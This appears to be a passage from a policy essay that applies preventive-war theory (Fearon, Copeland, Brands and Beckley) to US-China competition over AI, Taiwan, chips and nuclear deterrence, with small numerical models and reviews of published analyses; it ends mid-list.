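The United States fits this description only partly. China has about four times as many people and a much larger manufacturing industry, but the American economy is still bigger at market exchange rates. Copeland's main case is also disputable, because historians still disagree about how much German leaders wanted war in 1914.

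Fearon explains why a declining leader might fight a rival that has no plan to attack it. His example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling much more of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq great bargaining power over a country that needed that oil. Fearon also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

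A state that fears losing its lead still needs a plan for war that looks likely to work. Dong Sun Lee studied 14 shifts of power among great powers over two centuries, including those before the First World War and Pearl Harbor, and argues that the risk of war depended mainly on the declining state's military strategy. States with a "manoeuvre" strategy, which promises a quick victory, were more likely to attack than states that expected a long war of attrition. It is hard to see what quick strategy the United States could have against a nuclear-armed country of China's size.

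### A preventive war in two periods

A small model based on Fearon's reasoning shows how large a decline has to be before war looks attractive. Two governments share something that both value, such as influence in East Asia. All of it is worth 1 in each of two periods. The leader's chance of winning a war is p now and q later. War costs each side c, and the winner of a war fought now keeps everything for both periods. By fighting now, the leader can expect

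2p − c

If there is no war, the challenger can give the leader everything in the first period, which is worth 1. But nobody can make the challenger stay so generous once it is stronger. In the second period it could expect 1 − q − c from a war, so it will not accept less than that. The leader can therefore keep at most q + c, and never more than 1. The best peace that the leader can believe in is worth

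1 + min(1, q + c)

These are the results for a leader that starts with a 90 percent chance of winning (p = 0.9):

| Later chance of winning (q) | Cost of war (c) | War now | Best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | Peace is possible |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | Peace |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | Peace |

In the one case that ends in war, both governments know all the numbers and both would prefer a deal. Suppose they agreed that the leader would get 1.75 over the two periods and the challenger 0.25. Fighting now would give them only 1.7 and 0.1. But the deal requires the challenger to settle for 0.25 in the second period, when it could expect 0.5 from a war. The leader foresees this, so it doesn't trust the deal.

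When war does this little damage, the leader fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 60 percent. But if it had only a 60 percent chance now, it would never do better by fighting, however far it expected that chance to fall. This fits Copeland's view that leaders with a clear military advantage are the dangerous ones, at least where there are several great powers.

A fall to 0.7 makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. If the challenger later demanded as much as it could get, the leader would keep only q − c, or 0.6. Peace would then be worth 1.6 in total to the leader, so it would fight now. Fearon's model is closer to this case because the rising state makes the demands.

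If c is set to 1 to represent nuclear war, peace is clearly the better choice. But leaders may hope that a war will stay conventional. If they thought the chance of nuclear war was 10 percent, the expected cost would be only 0.19, and with q at 0.4 war would still be slightly better than peace (1.61 to 1.59). A cost of 1 is surely too low for the loss of whole cities, though. With a cost of 10, a 2 percent risk of nuclear war would be enough to make peace the better choice.

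The model leaves out a great deal:

- **Other responses to decline.** A leader can build more weapons, find allies or try to slow its rival's growth. Deterrence also costs money, and Powell shows that a state may prefer war if guarding against an attack forever would cost more than removing the threat.
- **Doubt about the future.** Real leaders do not know q. They may expect a decline that never comes.
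- **Recovery after defeat.** In the model, victory settles everything. But in an interview with Tufts Now (2026), the political scientist Michael Beckley pointed out that Germany lost the First World War and was a threat again only 20 years later.
- **Ways of limiting the shift.** Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving up some sources of its new strength, if this persuades its rival not to attack. European states once did something similar when they compensated each other for territorial gains.
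- **Everyone else.** The model has no allies, voters or generals, and either side can hand over any share of what they are disputing.

The model suggests that the United States will stay at peace as long as its leaders believe that a war with China could go nuclear. A lead of months in AI models also doesn't give the country anything close to a 90 percent chance of winning such a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a more extreme case, in which one country is about to build AI far more capable than any human and its rival fears a sudden and permanent loss of power.

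### Both sides expect to win

A narrowing lead can make it harder to tell who would win a war, and Kroenig and Fearon both count such uncertainty as a cause of war. Fearon adds that a rising or declining state may fight to prove that it is stronger than others think.

Specialists already disagree about how good the Chinese armed forces are. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, interviewed officers and officials from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and other countries who had dealt directly with the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They concluded that it could have serious trouble in wartime with command, submarine warfare, supply and operations that combine several services. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, emphasizes what China has already built, including dozens of hardened air bases, a fast-growing missile force and civilian ferries that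 can launch amphibious armoured vehicles. Both accounts could be accurate, since China may have excellent equipment and officers who cannot yet use it well together. Nobody can say how far those weaknesses would offset the equipment in a war.

Xi may not know how capable his forces are either. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, invented maintenance records and defective weapons among the possible effects of corruption in the PLA and its suppliers. If false reports reach Xi unchallenged, he could think his forces are better than they are. The purges might have the opposite effect by making him distrust good news.

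Uncertainty can make war less likely, because a leader who doubts his own army is more likely to wait. This seems to be part of the reason for China's present restraint. Learning more about an opponent can also make war more likely. Powell points out that this happened during 1939, when Britain became surer of Hitler's aims and concluded that it could not satisfy him.

Open displays of strength, such as exercises and weapons tests, can reduce misjudgement by showing a rival what it would face. Regular talks between commanders can also clear up some mistakes. These measures work well for ships and missiles, but not for secret cyber weapons.

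### Allies lose confidence

An ally that stops trusting American protection may build its own nuclear weapons or seek better terms with China, even while the United States is still the strongest power. South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Richard Nixon withdrew a division of American troops. It dropped the programme under American pressure. Taiwan also worked towards a bomb until the United States forced it to stop in 1988.

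South Korea had new reasons for doubt in August 2026. *The Goldilocks Fallacy* (Sohn and Lee, 2026) quotes a social media post in which Trump described North Korea as "unthreatening and respectful". He also reduced military exercises with South Korea and criticised its government for not helping in the war against Iran, according to CNA's *Japan defence minister says US, South Korea cooperation 'critical' for security* (2026). Japan's defence minister responded by stressing how much the region's security depended on cooperation between the US and South Korea.

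Since 1967, Japanese governments have promised not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. The Korea Daily's *Japan nuclear policy* (2026) reports that the government is considering whether to let in American warships that carry them. That would tie Japan more closely to American protection, which is nearly the opposite of building its own nuclear weapons.

The greater danger may be that one country's decision to build nuclear weapons leads another to do the same. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports on a CSIS survey which suggests that if either Japan or South Korea made that decision, support for following could rise quickly in the other. Survey answers about a hypothetical are weak evidence of what a government would do. But neither country would start from scratch, because Japan already has tonnes of separated plutonium and both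 have advanced nuclear industries.

New nuclear powers could bring war closer while they are still building their first weapons, because China or North Korea would have a reason to launch a preventive attack on the weapons programme. Once the new powers had weapons that could survive an attack, they might be safer than before, but a regional crisis would then involve more governments that could start a nuclear war.

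A country that accommodates China might avoid war itself, but it could weaken the defence of others. If Japan closed its bases to American forces during a war over Taiwan, the United States would struggle to fight there. Beijing has tried to discourage Japan from helping. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which could give Japanese forces a legal basis to act. China then cancelled flights and banned Japanese seafood. American intelligence agencies think it wanted to punish Japan and deter other countries from making similar statements, according to their annual threat assessment (ODNI, 2026).

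Washington is trying to make its promises to defend allies more believable. The Pentagon wants to give tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for use on or near a battlefield, a larger part in defending allies against China or Russia. It will probably not return them to South Korea, where the United States kept them until 1991, according to *US unlikely to send tactical nuclear weapons back to Korean Peninsula* (Bahk, 2026). Relying more on such weapons could reassure allies, but it could also make a regional war more likely to turn nuclear.

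The doubts in South Korea came from what Trump said and did, and had little to do with Chinese progress in technology.

### A challenger whose rise has stalled

Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, argue that a challenger is most dangerous when its rise stalls. Fast growth gives it a strong military and large ambitions, and then a long slowdown convinces its leaders that waiting no longer favors them. Beckley (2023), in *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, calls such countries the most dangerous kind of the past 150 years. The main examples are Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941.

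A power that has peaked gains nothing by waiting, which explains why it would fight now rather than later. In the two-period model, China would be the declining leader, p would be its chance of taking Taiwan now, and q would be its smaller chance later.

China's economic growth has slowed a great deal since the 2000s, and its population has been shrinking since 2022. But *Peak China?* (2025), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, points out that a peak is hard to recognize while it is happening. Different kinds of power can also peak at different times. China's navy, its missile force and its position in batteries and AI have continued to improve even as growth has slowed. Chinese generals could therefore still advise Xi to wait, even if his economists are pessimistic.

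A review in Responsible Statecraft (2022) objected that Brands and Beckley rely on analogies with the years before 1914 and 1941. Neither Germany nor Japan faced nuclear weapons, and Japan attacked after the United States had cut off most of its oil. The Soviet Union is a counterexample. Its growth stalled in the 1970s and 1980s, and it invaded Afghanistan in 1979, but it later withdrew and gave up Eastern Europe without a major war. Beckley put the point more cautiously in 2026, when he told Tufts Now that *some* declining powers strike while they still can. He named Russia as an example and said he feared China might do the same.

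If Brands and Beckley are right, a larger American lead would lower China's chance of winning a war, but it could also persuade Chinese leaders that their chances will only get worse.

### Could China take Taiwan?

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China. American intelligence agencies judged in the March 2026 ODNI assessment that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed date for unification. They also reported that Chinese officials knew an invasion would be extremely difficult and might well fail, especially if the United States intervened.

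This assessment was less alarming than some earlier warnings. Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) contrasted it with a Pentagon report from late 2025, which said China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027 and was refining options to take the island by "brute force". Both can be true, since an army may prepare for a war its government has not decided to fight. Liang (2026) makes a similar point about the 2027 date in *U.S. Intelligence*. In 2023 the CIA's director said Xi had told his forces to be ready by then, and many people mistook this for a planned invasion date.

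China is putting more pressure on Taiwan and getting better at the hardest parts of an invasion. Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone 20 times in 2019 and 3,075 times in 2024, according to the USCC. The zone extends well beyond Taiwan's airspace, so entering it is not an attack, but frequent flights make it harder to notice when an attack is beginning. In March 2025, China linked three new landing barges into a pier about 820 metres long, which could reportedly unload hundreds of armoured vehicles a day without a port.

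Those barges and ferries would still have to cross the strait. Jones and colleagues call submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel" because the navy has been slow to develop modern ways of finding enemy submarines. American submarines could do great damage to an invasion fleet. Jones and colleagues want the United States and its allies to add large numbers of cheap underwater drones that could lay mines and attack ships. Taiwan is also building up its own drone industry, although Campbell (2026), in *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*, reports political and commercial obstacles.

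China could blockade Taiwan instead of invading. The Prospect Foundation, a think tank in Taipei, notes that the public part of the American assessment deals only with an invasion. American and Taiwanese officers have warned that China could begin a blockade within hours, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A blockade would leave Washington to decide whether to fire first, and China could call it off if it went badly.

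By October 2026, American officials thought an invasion before 2028 was unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They mainly cited delays to military preparations caused by Xi's anti-corruption campaign, and Beijing's hope that Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government. The risk could rise if the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which China accuses of seeking independence, won again, so the timing of any invasion may depend more on Taiwan's election than on American technology.

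### Do Taiwan's chips protect it?

Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. Many people there hope this gives the island a "silicon shield", both because China would hesitate to destroy factories its own economy needs and because the United States would defend factories it cannot replace. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, consider whether supply bottlenecks like this could deter a war over Taiwan better than aircraft carriers. One of their examples is the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

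The argument that China's need for Taiwan's chips discourages war is getting weaker. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from making advanced chips in foreign factories, including those of Taiwan's TSMC. If China stopped buying Taiwan's best chips, it would have less to lose from the destruction of the factories.

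The same plan is evidence against the idea that China wants Taiwan for its chips. If it did, it would have little reason to make its AI industry independent of them. Captured factories would be of limited use because they need foreign machines, spare parts, software and chemicals. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the chip industry.

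China could instead gain by cutting off Taiwan's chips. Nvidia depends on TSMC, while Huawei now gets most of its chips from factories on the mainland. A war or blockade that stopped Taiwanese production would therefore hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones, although the United States would keep the chips it already had. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that as Washington tries harder to hold back Chinese AI, a cornered China may look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. But there is no public evidence that Beijing plans to attack for this reason, and a war would severely damage China's trade.

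The argument about American needs has become stronger as AI has grown. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system alone relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This gives Washington a powerful reason to prevent a war, and perhaps to fight one. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that dependence on a few factories could draw the United States into a war with a nuclear-armed rival, and that the fighting might destroy the factories anyway.

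Moving chip production to the United States would reduce American dependence on Taiwan and the protection Taiwan gets from that dependence. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new factories will make much difference soon enough, because they are short of workers and water. For the next few years, chips will probably protect Taiwan mainly by giving the United States a reason to defend it.

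### Does Beijing care about a few months in AI?

Kroenig's argument requires Chinese leaders to be more willing to attack Taiwan as the American lead shrinks. The public American assessments give little sign that a gap of months in AI models has this effect. ODNI names three things that Beijing will almost certainly consider before using force:

- how ready the PLA is
- what Taiwan does, including its politics
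- whether the United States would intervene

The ODNI list does not include an AI lead, and neither do the main reasons American officials gave in October for expecting no invasion before 2028. The list is not complete, and Chinese leaders may have private reasons that American agencies have missed. But purges, elections and the difficulty of landing an army on a defended coast are much easier to connect to a decision about war than an AI lead is.

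AI could still matter indirectly, by changing how ready Beijing thinks its army is. Better AI could help the PLA find American ships, or help American and Taiwanese forces direct drones against a landing. But armed forces need years of practice to use such systems well, as the American experience with Maven showed. A government trying to deter an invasion in 2028 would probably gain more from mines, missiles and submarines in place by then than from another few months' lead in AI models.

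## Could a large American lead itself cause a war?

A lead of a few months in AI models probably matters little to a Chinese decision about Taiwan, but a much larger lead might matter a great deal, because Chinese leaders could conclude that their nuclear weapons would soon stop protecting them. Kroenig expects American superiority to keep China cautious. The opposing view is that China would have a reason to act before that superiority was complete.

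Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will break the deterrence that has kept the superpowers out of total war. The argument that it could lead to war runs as follows:

1. The United States gains the ability to destroy or block nearly all of China's nuclear retaliation, or Chinese leaders come to believe that it soon will.
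2. China could then no longer make a war too costly for the United States, so it would have to give in over Taiwan, or even over the survival of Communist Party rule.
3. An American promise not to exploit this position would not bind a later president.
4. China therefore has a reason to act while it still can, by attacking American AI projects or by moving first in a crisis.

This is Fearon's account of preventive war, with China as the declining state. The risk depends on what Beijing believes, so an American lead might provoke China to start a war even if that lead could never disarm China.

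### How China could lose its second strike

China keeps nuclear missiles in silos, on mobile launchers and on submarines, and has a few nuclear bombers. To disarm it, the United States would have to find these weapons, interrupt the orders to use them and shoot down any missiles that China still managed to launch. AI could help with each task.

Modern missiles are accurate enough to destroy silos, which cannot move. A mobile launcher survives because the enemy does not know where it is. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they collect far more images than people can examine. AI could search the images, combine them with intercepted signals and follow a launcher to its hiding place. It could also pick out the faint sound of a submarine from the recordings of many underwater sensors.

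Cyberattacks could stop China from using weapons the United States had not found. Launch crews need orders from the leadership, and analysts believe China stores many warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, so even more people would need orders. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes an extreme case, a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. The effect might last only hours or days, so an attacker would still have to destroy the missiles before it wore off.

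A larger missile defence system might stop the few Chinese missiles left after an American first strike. The United States built its 44 interceptors in Alaska and California mainly to defend against North Korea, and China could overwhelm them with a full attack. In 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a much bigger shield with interceptors in space. He wants it to stop Chinese and Russian missiles too.

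A simple calculation shows how these threats combine. Suppose China has n missiles with one warhead each. An American strike destroys each missile with probability k, and the shield stops each survivor with probability d. On average n(1 − k)(1 − d) warheads get through. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none gets through is

[1 − (1 − k)(1 − d)]ⁿ

| Chinese missiles | Destroyed on the ground | Survivors intercepted | Average number that get through | Chance that none does |
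|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 95% | 80% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 300 | 95% | 80% | 3 | 5% |
| 300 | 99% | 80% | 0.6 | 55% |

Even in the best case for the attacker, it has nearly a one-in-five chance of losing at least one city. But Chinese planners would see from the same table how much protection they lose if American sensors improve from 95 to 99 percent, and that tripling their missiles restores much of it. Real outcomes would not be independent, since one successful cyberattack might disable many missiles together and one good decoy might save many.

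### How far is China's build-up a response?

China is adding missiles. The US Defense Department estimated China's stockpile at a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024, and it expected more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021, American researchers studying satellite images found three new fields in northern China with room for about 320 missile silos.

Hiim, Fravel and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, studied Chinese-language sources and attributed much of the change in China's nuclear policy to fear of American capabilities. Chinese strategists worried about missile defences and precise conventional weapons, and thought Washington was becoming more willing to use nuclear weapons in a limited way. Tong Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, places greater emphasis on politics. He argues that Chinese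 leaders came to see a larger arsenal as a way to make Washington accept China's rise, without a precise idea of how the extra warheads would do so.

The silos fit the first explanation fairly well. If American planners assigned two warheads to each silo, the new fields alone would require 640, more than a third of the long-range warheads the United States keeps deployed. China is also building satellites and radars that could let it fire on warning, before incoming missiles land. But it has also added accurate medium-range missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, which seem more useful for a limited war in Asia than for retaliation against American cities. These missiles fit Ford's fear that China wants freedom to coerce its neighbours. American capabilities probably explain a good part of the build-up, but not all of it.

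The American lead in AI models cannot have started China's nuclear build-up, because work on the silos began before ChatGPT existed. Further American progress in sensing and missile defence could still push China to build more weapons. It could also lead China to adopt a policy of firing on warning, which risks a response to an attack that isn't happening. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty had to decide within minutes whether to believe the warning.

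### Would countermeasures defeat even very advanced AI?

Fearon doubts that AI could produce the shift in power that would be dangerous under his own theory. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by RAND, he considers everything from present systems to superintelligence and concludes that none of it is likely to disarm a country that arranges its nuclear forces carefully.

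His argument rests on limits that apply to any computer. Even a superintelligence could not foresee an order that depends on a coin a general tosses in private. It also could not reliably predict an event that depends on thousands of interacting parts, such as a disarming strike. American forces would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation beforehand. A president would never know whether k in the table above was 99 percent or 90 percent.

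The target can also make the problem harder at much lower cost. Fearon discusses a range of measures, many of which would not require advanced AI:

| Threat | Possible countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Sensors that find submarines and launchers | Decoys, bombers kept in the air, and missile submarines in an inland lake that enemy hunters cannot reach |
| Cyberattacks on command systems | Computers with no link to outside networks, and printed tables of random codes |
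| Near-perfect missile defence | Missiles that change course at random, underwater drones, and small nuclear devices smuggled into the enemy's country |

Russia has already done something similar. Its worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel beneath such defences. Fearon considers even North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside those of its enemies, quite secure against invasion because it could probably retaliate.

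Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. China could keep accepting more risk over something it considered vital, even if American drones and missiles had beaten its army. AI could still help decide a conventional fight over territory that matters less, or help China disable American forces in the Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan.

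One objection is that nobody can say what a superintelligence would be unable to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that speculating about whether it could overcome nuclear deterrence might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that if we may imagine any power at all, the only rational course would be to try to destroy all AGI work everywhere at once, and racing to build AGI would make little sense. The limits he describes are also more solid than a forecast about a particular weapon, because they come from physics and missing information.

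Timing is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument, because countermeasures such as new submarines take years to build, while AI might improve the attacker's chances in months. He accepts that a country whose second-strike capability was weakening would rush to restore it, and that the rush could be dangerous. Programming missiles in advance, so that nobody can interfere with later orders, would also make them harder to call back. Even then, he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He is more concerned about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to fire.

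### Can a lead in AI grow by itself?

Fearon's countermeasures are most likely to work if the American lead grows slowly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that it might grow very quickly, because AI that does AI research could create better AI researchers, which would then speed up the work again. The first country to reach this stage might gain a "strategic monopoly", along with weapons that its rivals could not match.

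The early part of this process seems to have begun. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal company data, thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company and tasks with clear instructions, so it leaves out much of what makes a country powerful.

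A lead can grow in this way even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Suppose a Chinese developer follows exactly the same path as an American one, τ months later, while both are improving at v times the old pace. The gap in capability, measured in months of progress at the old pace, is then

gap = v × τ

If the pace of AI progress doubles, a six-month lag amounts to a year of progress at the old pace. If AI made research ten times faster, the same lag would amount to five years. Nobody has shown a tenfold speed-up, but faster progress could make a constant six-month lead more alarming to the side that is behind.

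The lag could grow if the follower had fewer chips, because AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. The United States has far more computing power than China. But faster research would not speed up the arrival of new weapons by as much, because a country would still have to build factories, test the weapons and train soldiers to use them. Fearon expects these steps to remain slow.

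Spying and imitation could shrink the lag. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, mentions a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and the reported theft of trade secrets from Google by a Chinese national. In 2025 Anthropic claimed to be protected against skilled non-government attackers, a lower standard than protection against a state. A spy who copied a model's weights would immediately close the gap with that model. Distillation, which American officials accuse Moonshot of using, is slower but doesn't require a break-in.

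Theft and distillation work better when AI progress is slow. If progress became ten times faster, a model stolen six months ago would be behind by what used to be five years of progress, so a thief would need continuous access. The thief would also need enough chips to run many copies of the stolen model. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so a company could prevent it by keeping its best system to itself. Imitation could plausibly keep the American lead short at the speed of progress METR measured, but it would be much less reliable against the runaway process that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

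### What a sudden advantage looks like

Two disclosures in the first week of December 2026 suggest how abruptly AI can change what an attacker is able to do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, so a guarded military network would be much harder to enter.

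On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer American standards, which should also resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

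American companies and officials knew of weaknesses for some time before other governments did, which could worry Chinese leaders. A less open government might have kept the weaknesses secret and exploited them. But two companies reached the result independently, which suggests that a third could too, perhaps in China. The announcement also encourages everyone to move to safer systems, which would reduce the advantage within a few years at most.

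Fearon's defence of command systems would still work fairly well if a mathematical discovery broke encryption. He proposed combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. The discovery would not help anyone guess a truly random code that the sender uses only once. It would still show that a country can lose, without any warning from outside, protection it had relied on for decades.

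### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that fear of a decisive advantage could also discourage states from seeking one. They argue that if one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that no country would try because each would expect this. They call this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked.

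Sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference in the training of a model. If that failed, a rival could openly attack data centres or power stations with cyberweapons, and in the end with missiles. For the threat to keep the peace, several things would have to be true:

- Each side can tell how close the other is to a dangerous breakthrough.
- Each can disable the other's project in time.
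- Both know which actions would provoke an attack.
- Data centres are far enough from cities that an attack would kill few people.
- The victim treats the attack as a limited act and does not respond with a wider war.

Satellites can help with detection because the largest data centres are easy to see. But Brundage explains in the Perry World House collection that this is not enough, because a country may control computers in another country's territory, the same chips can do many kinds of work, and a better algorithm cannot be seen from above. The crucial advance might therefore happen undetected in a known data centre.

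Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. Anthropic's experience supports this. In November 2026 the company announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. A Chinese intelligence officer would know far less than Anthropic, which could examine everything it owned and still had to rely on a forecast.

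A threat to attack the other country's AI facilities is hard to believe because an attack would probably escalate. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Data centres are already targets in war. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither of those countries could reply with nuclear weapons.

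Sabotage can also make the victim more determined. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded by starting a larger and more secret weapons programme. AI developers could likewise spread their work over more sites and hide it better.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence because a state has to attack first, over something its rival has not yet built, rather than retaliate after an attack that is usually unmistakable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so it is better to agree on measures that make this less dangerous.

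Even if secret sabotage is likely, it might not prevent a race, because a government might expect to hide its project, repair the damage or finish before anyone acted. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead recommend that the United States strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. If both countries were confident that they could survive a rival's breakthrough, each would have less reason to start a war to stop it.

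### How likely is a preventive attack?

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive war. They concluded that war was unlikely, and that a state was relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

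The second conclusion implies that the United States might be the attacker if it developed AGI first, whereas most discussion concerns the country that is behind. A state that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have new means of attack, while a state that only feared another's AGI would have to act on a guess. An American attack would contradict Kroenig's picture of a status quo power using its superiority only to defend.

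The history of nuclear weapons somewhat supports the view that such a war is unlikely. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, and decided against it. The Soviet Union raised the idea of striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969 but did not do so. States have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but those countries had no nuclear weapons, while China and the United States both have them.

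Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Even if they took it seriously, they might be unable to eliminate a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine them risking nuclear war over computer research that looks harmless. But President Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Brundage adds that Cold War governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence, while AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months.

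How much risk a government would accept depends on how long it expects the loss to last. The two-period model of preventive war can show this if the later period counts ten times as much as the present. Suppose China believes that an attack now has an even chance of stopping American superintelligence for good, and that it will otherwise lose everything later. Fighting is worth

0.5 × (1 + 10) − c = 5.5 − c

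and peace is worth only 1, so China would fight if it expected war to cost less than 4.5. If the two periods counted equally, fighting would be worth 1 − c and China would never choose it. With a cost of 10 for a nuclear war and 0.1 for a conventional one, China would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 44 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, and a higher cost for nuclear war would lower the limit. They show how much more dangerous a rival becomes if it expects to lose everything permanently.

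It is uncertain whether Chinese leaders believe that if the United States alone had superintelligence, the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, treats this as a premise that needs testing. Rendall and colleagues observe that China is not clearly talking or acting as if it were racing to superintelligence. A government convinced that coming second would be ruinous would probably be doing more. The belief could spread as AI improves, and Trump has encouraged it by announcing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

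Rendall and colleagues also describe how an AI race could make war more likely even if neither side planned to stop its rival. Automated forces would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country losing ground might be tempted to let machines decide on nuclear launches; the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for retaliation. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing its networks were already compromised. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, because so many advanced chips come from there.

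### Is "use it or lose it" a false dilemma?

Analysts often say that a country with vulnerable missiles must "use them or lose them". Kroenig calls this a false dilemma, because the country can also wait or back down.

A rough calculation supports him as far as China is concerned. Let q be the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Let F be the harm a country suffers if it fires first, and W the harm if it waits and the enemy attacks. If it waits and no attack comes, it suffers no harm. Firing first looks better only if

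q > F ÷ W

For China, F and W are almost equal because the United States could devastate it in either case. So China would have to be nearly certain of an attack before firing first made sense.

The stronger side may have more reason to fire first. Suppose American leaders expected 3 Chinese warheads to get through after an American first strike, and 60 after a Chinese one. Firing first would then lower the expected number of hits if they thought the chance of a Chinese attack was above 5 percent. A president would have good reason to hold back, because striking first would mean starting a nuclear war, and probably losing some cities, to prevent an attack that would probably never come. But Chinese leaders could do the same calculation and fear that any alert they ordered would frighten Washington into attacking.

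Kroenig's reply is therefore strong against the claim that weakness would drive China to launch everything it has. It is weaker against more limited steps that a frightened government might take:

- sending launchers out of their bases
- giving commanders permission to fire if they lose contact with Beijing
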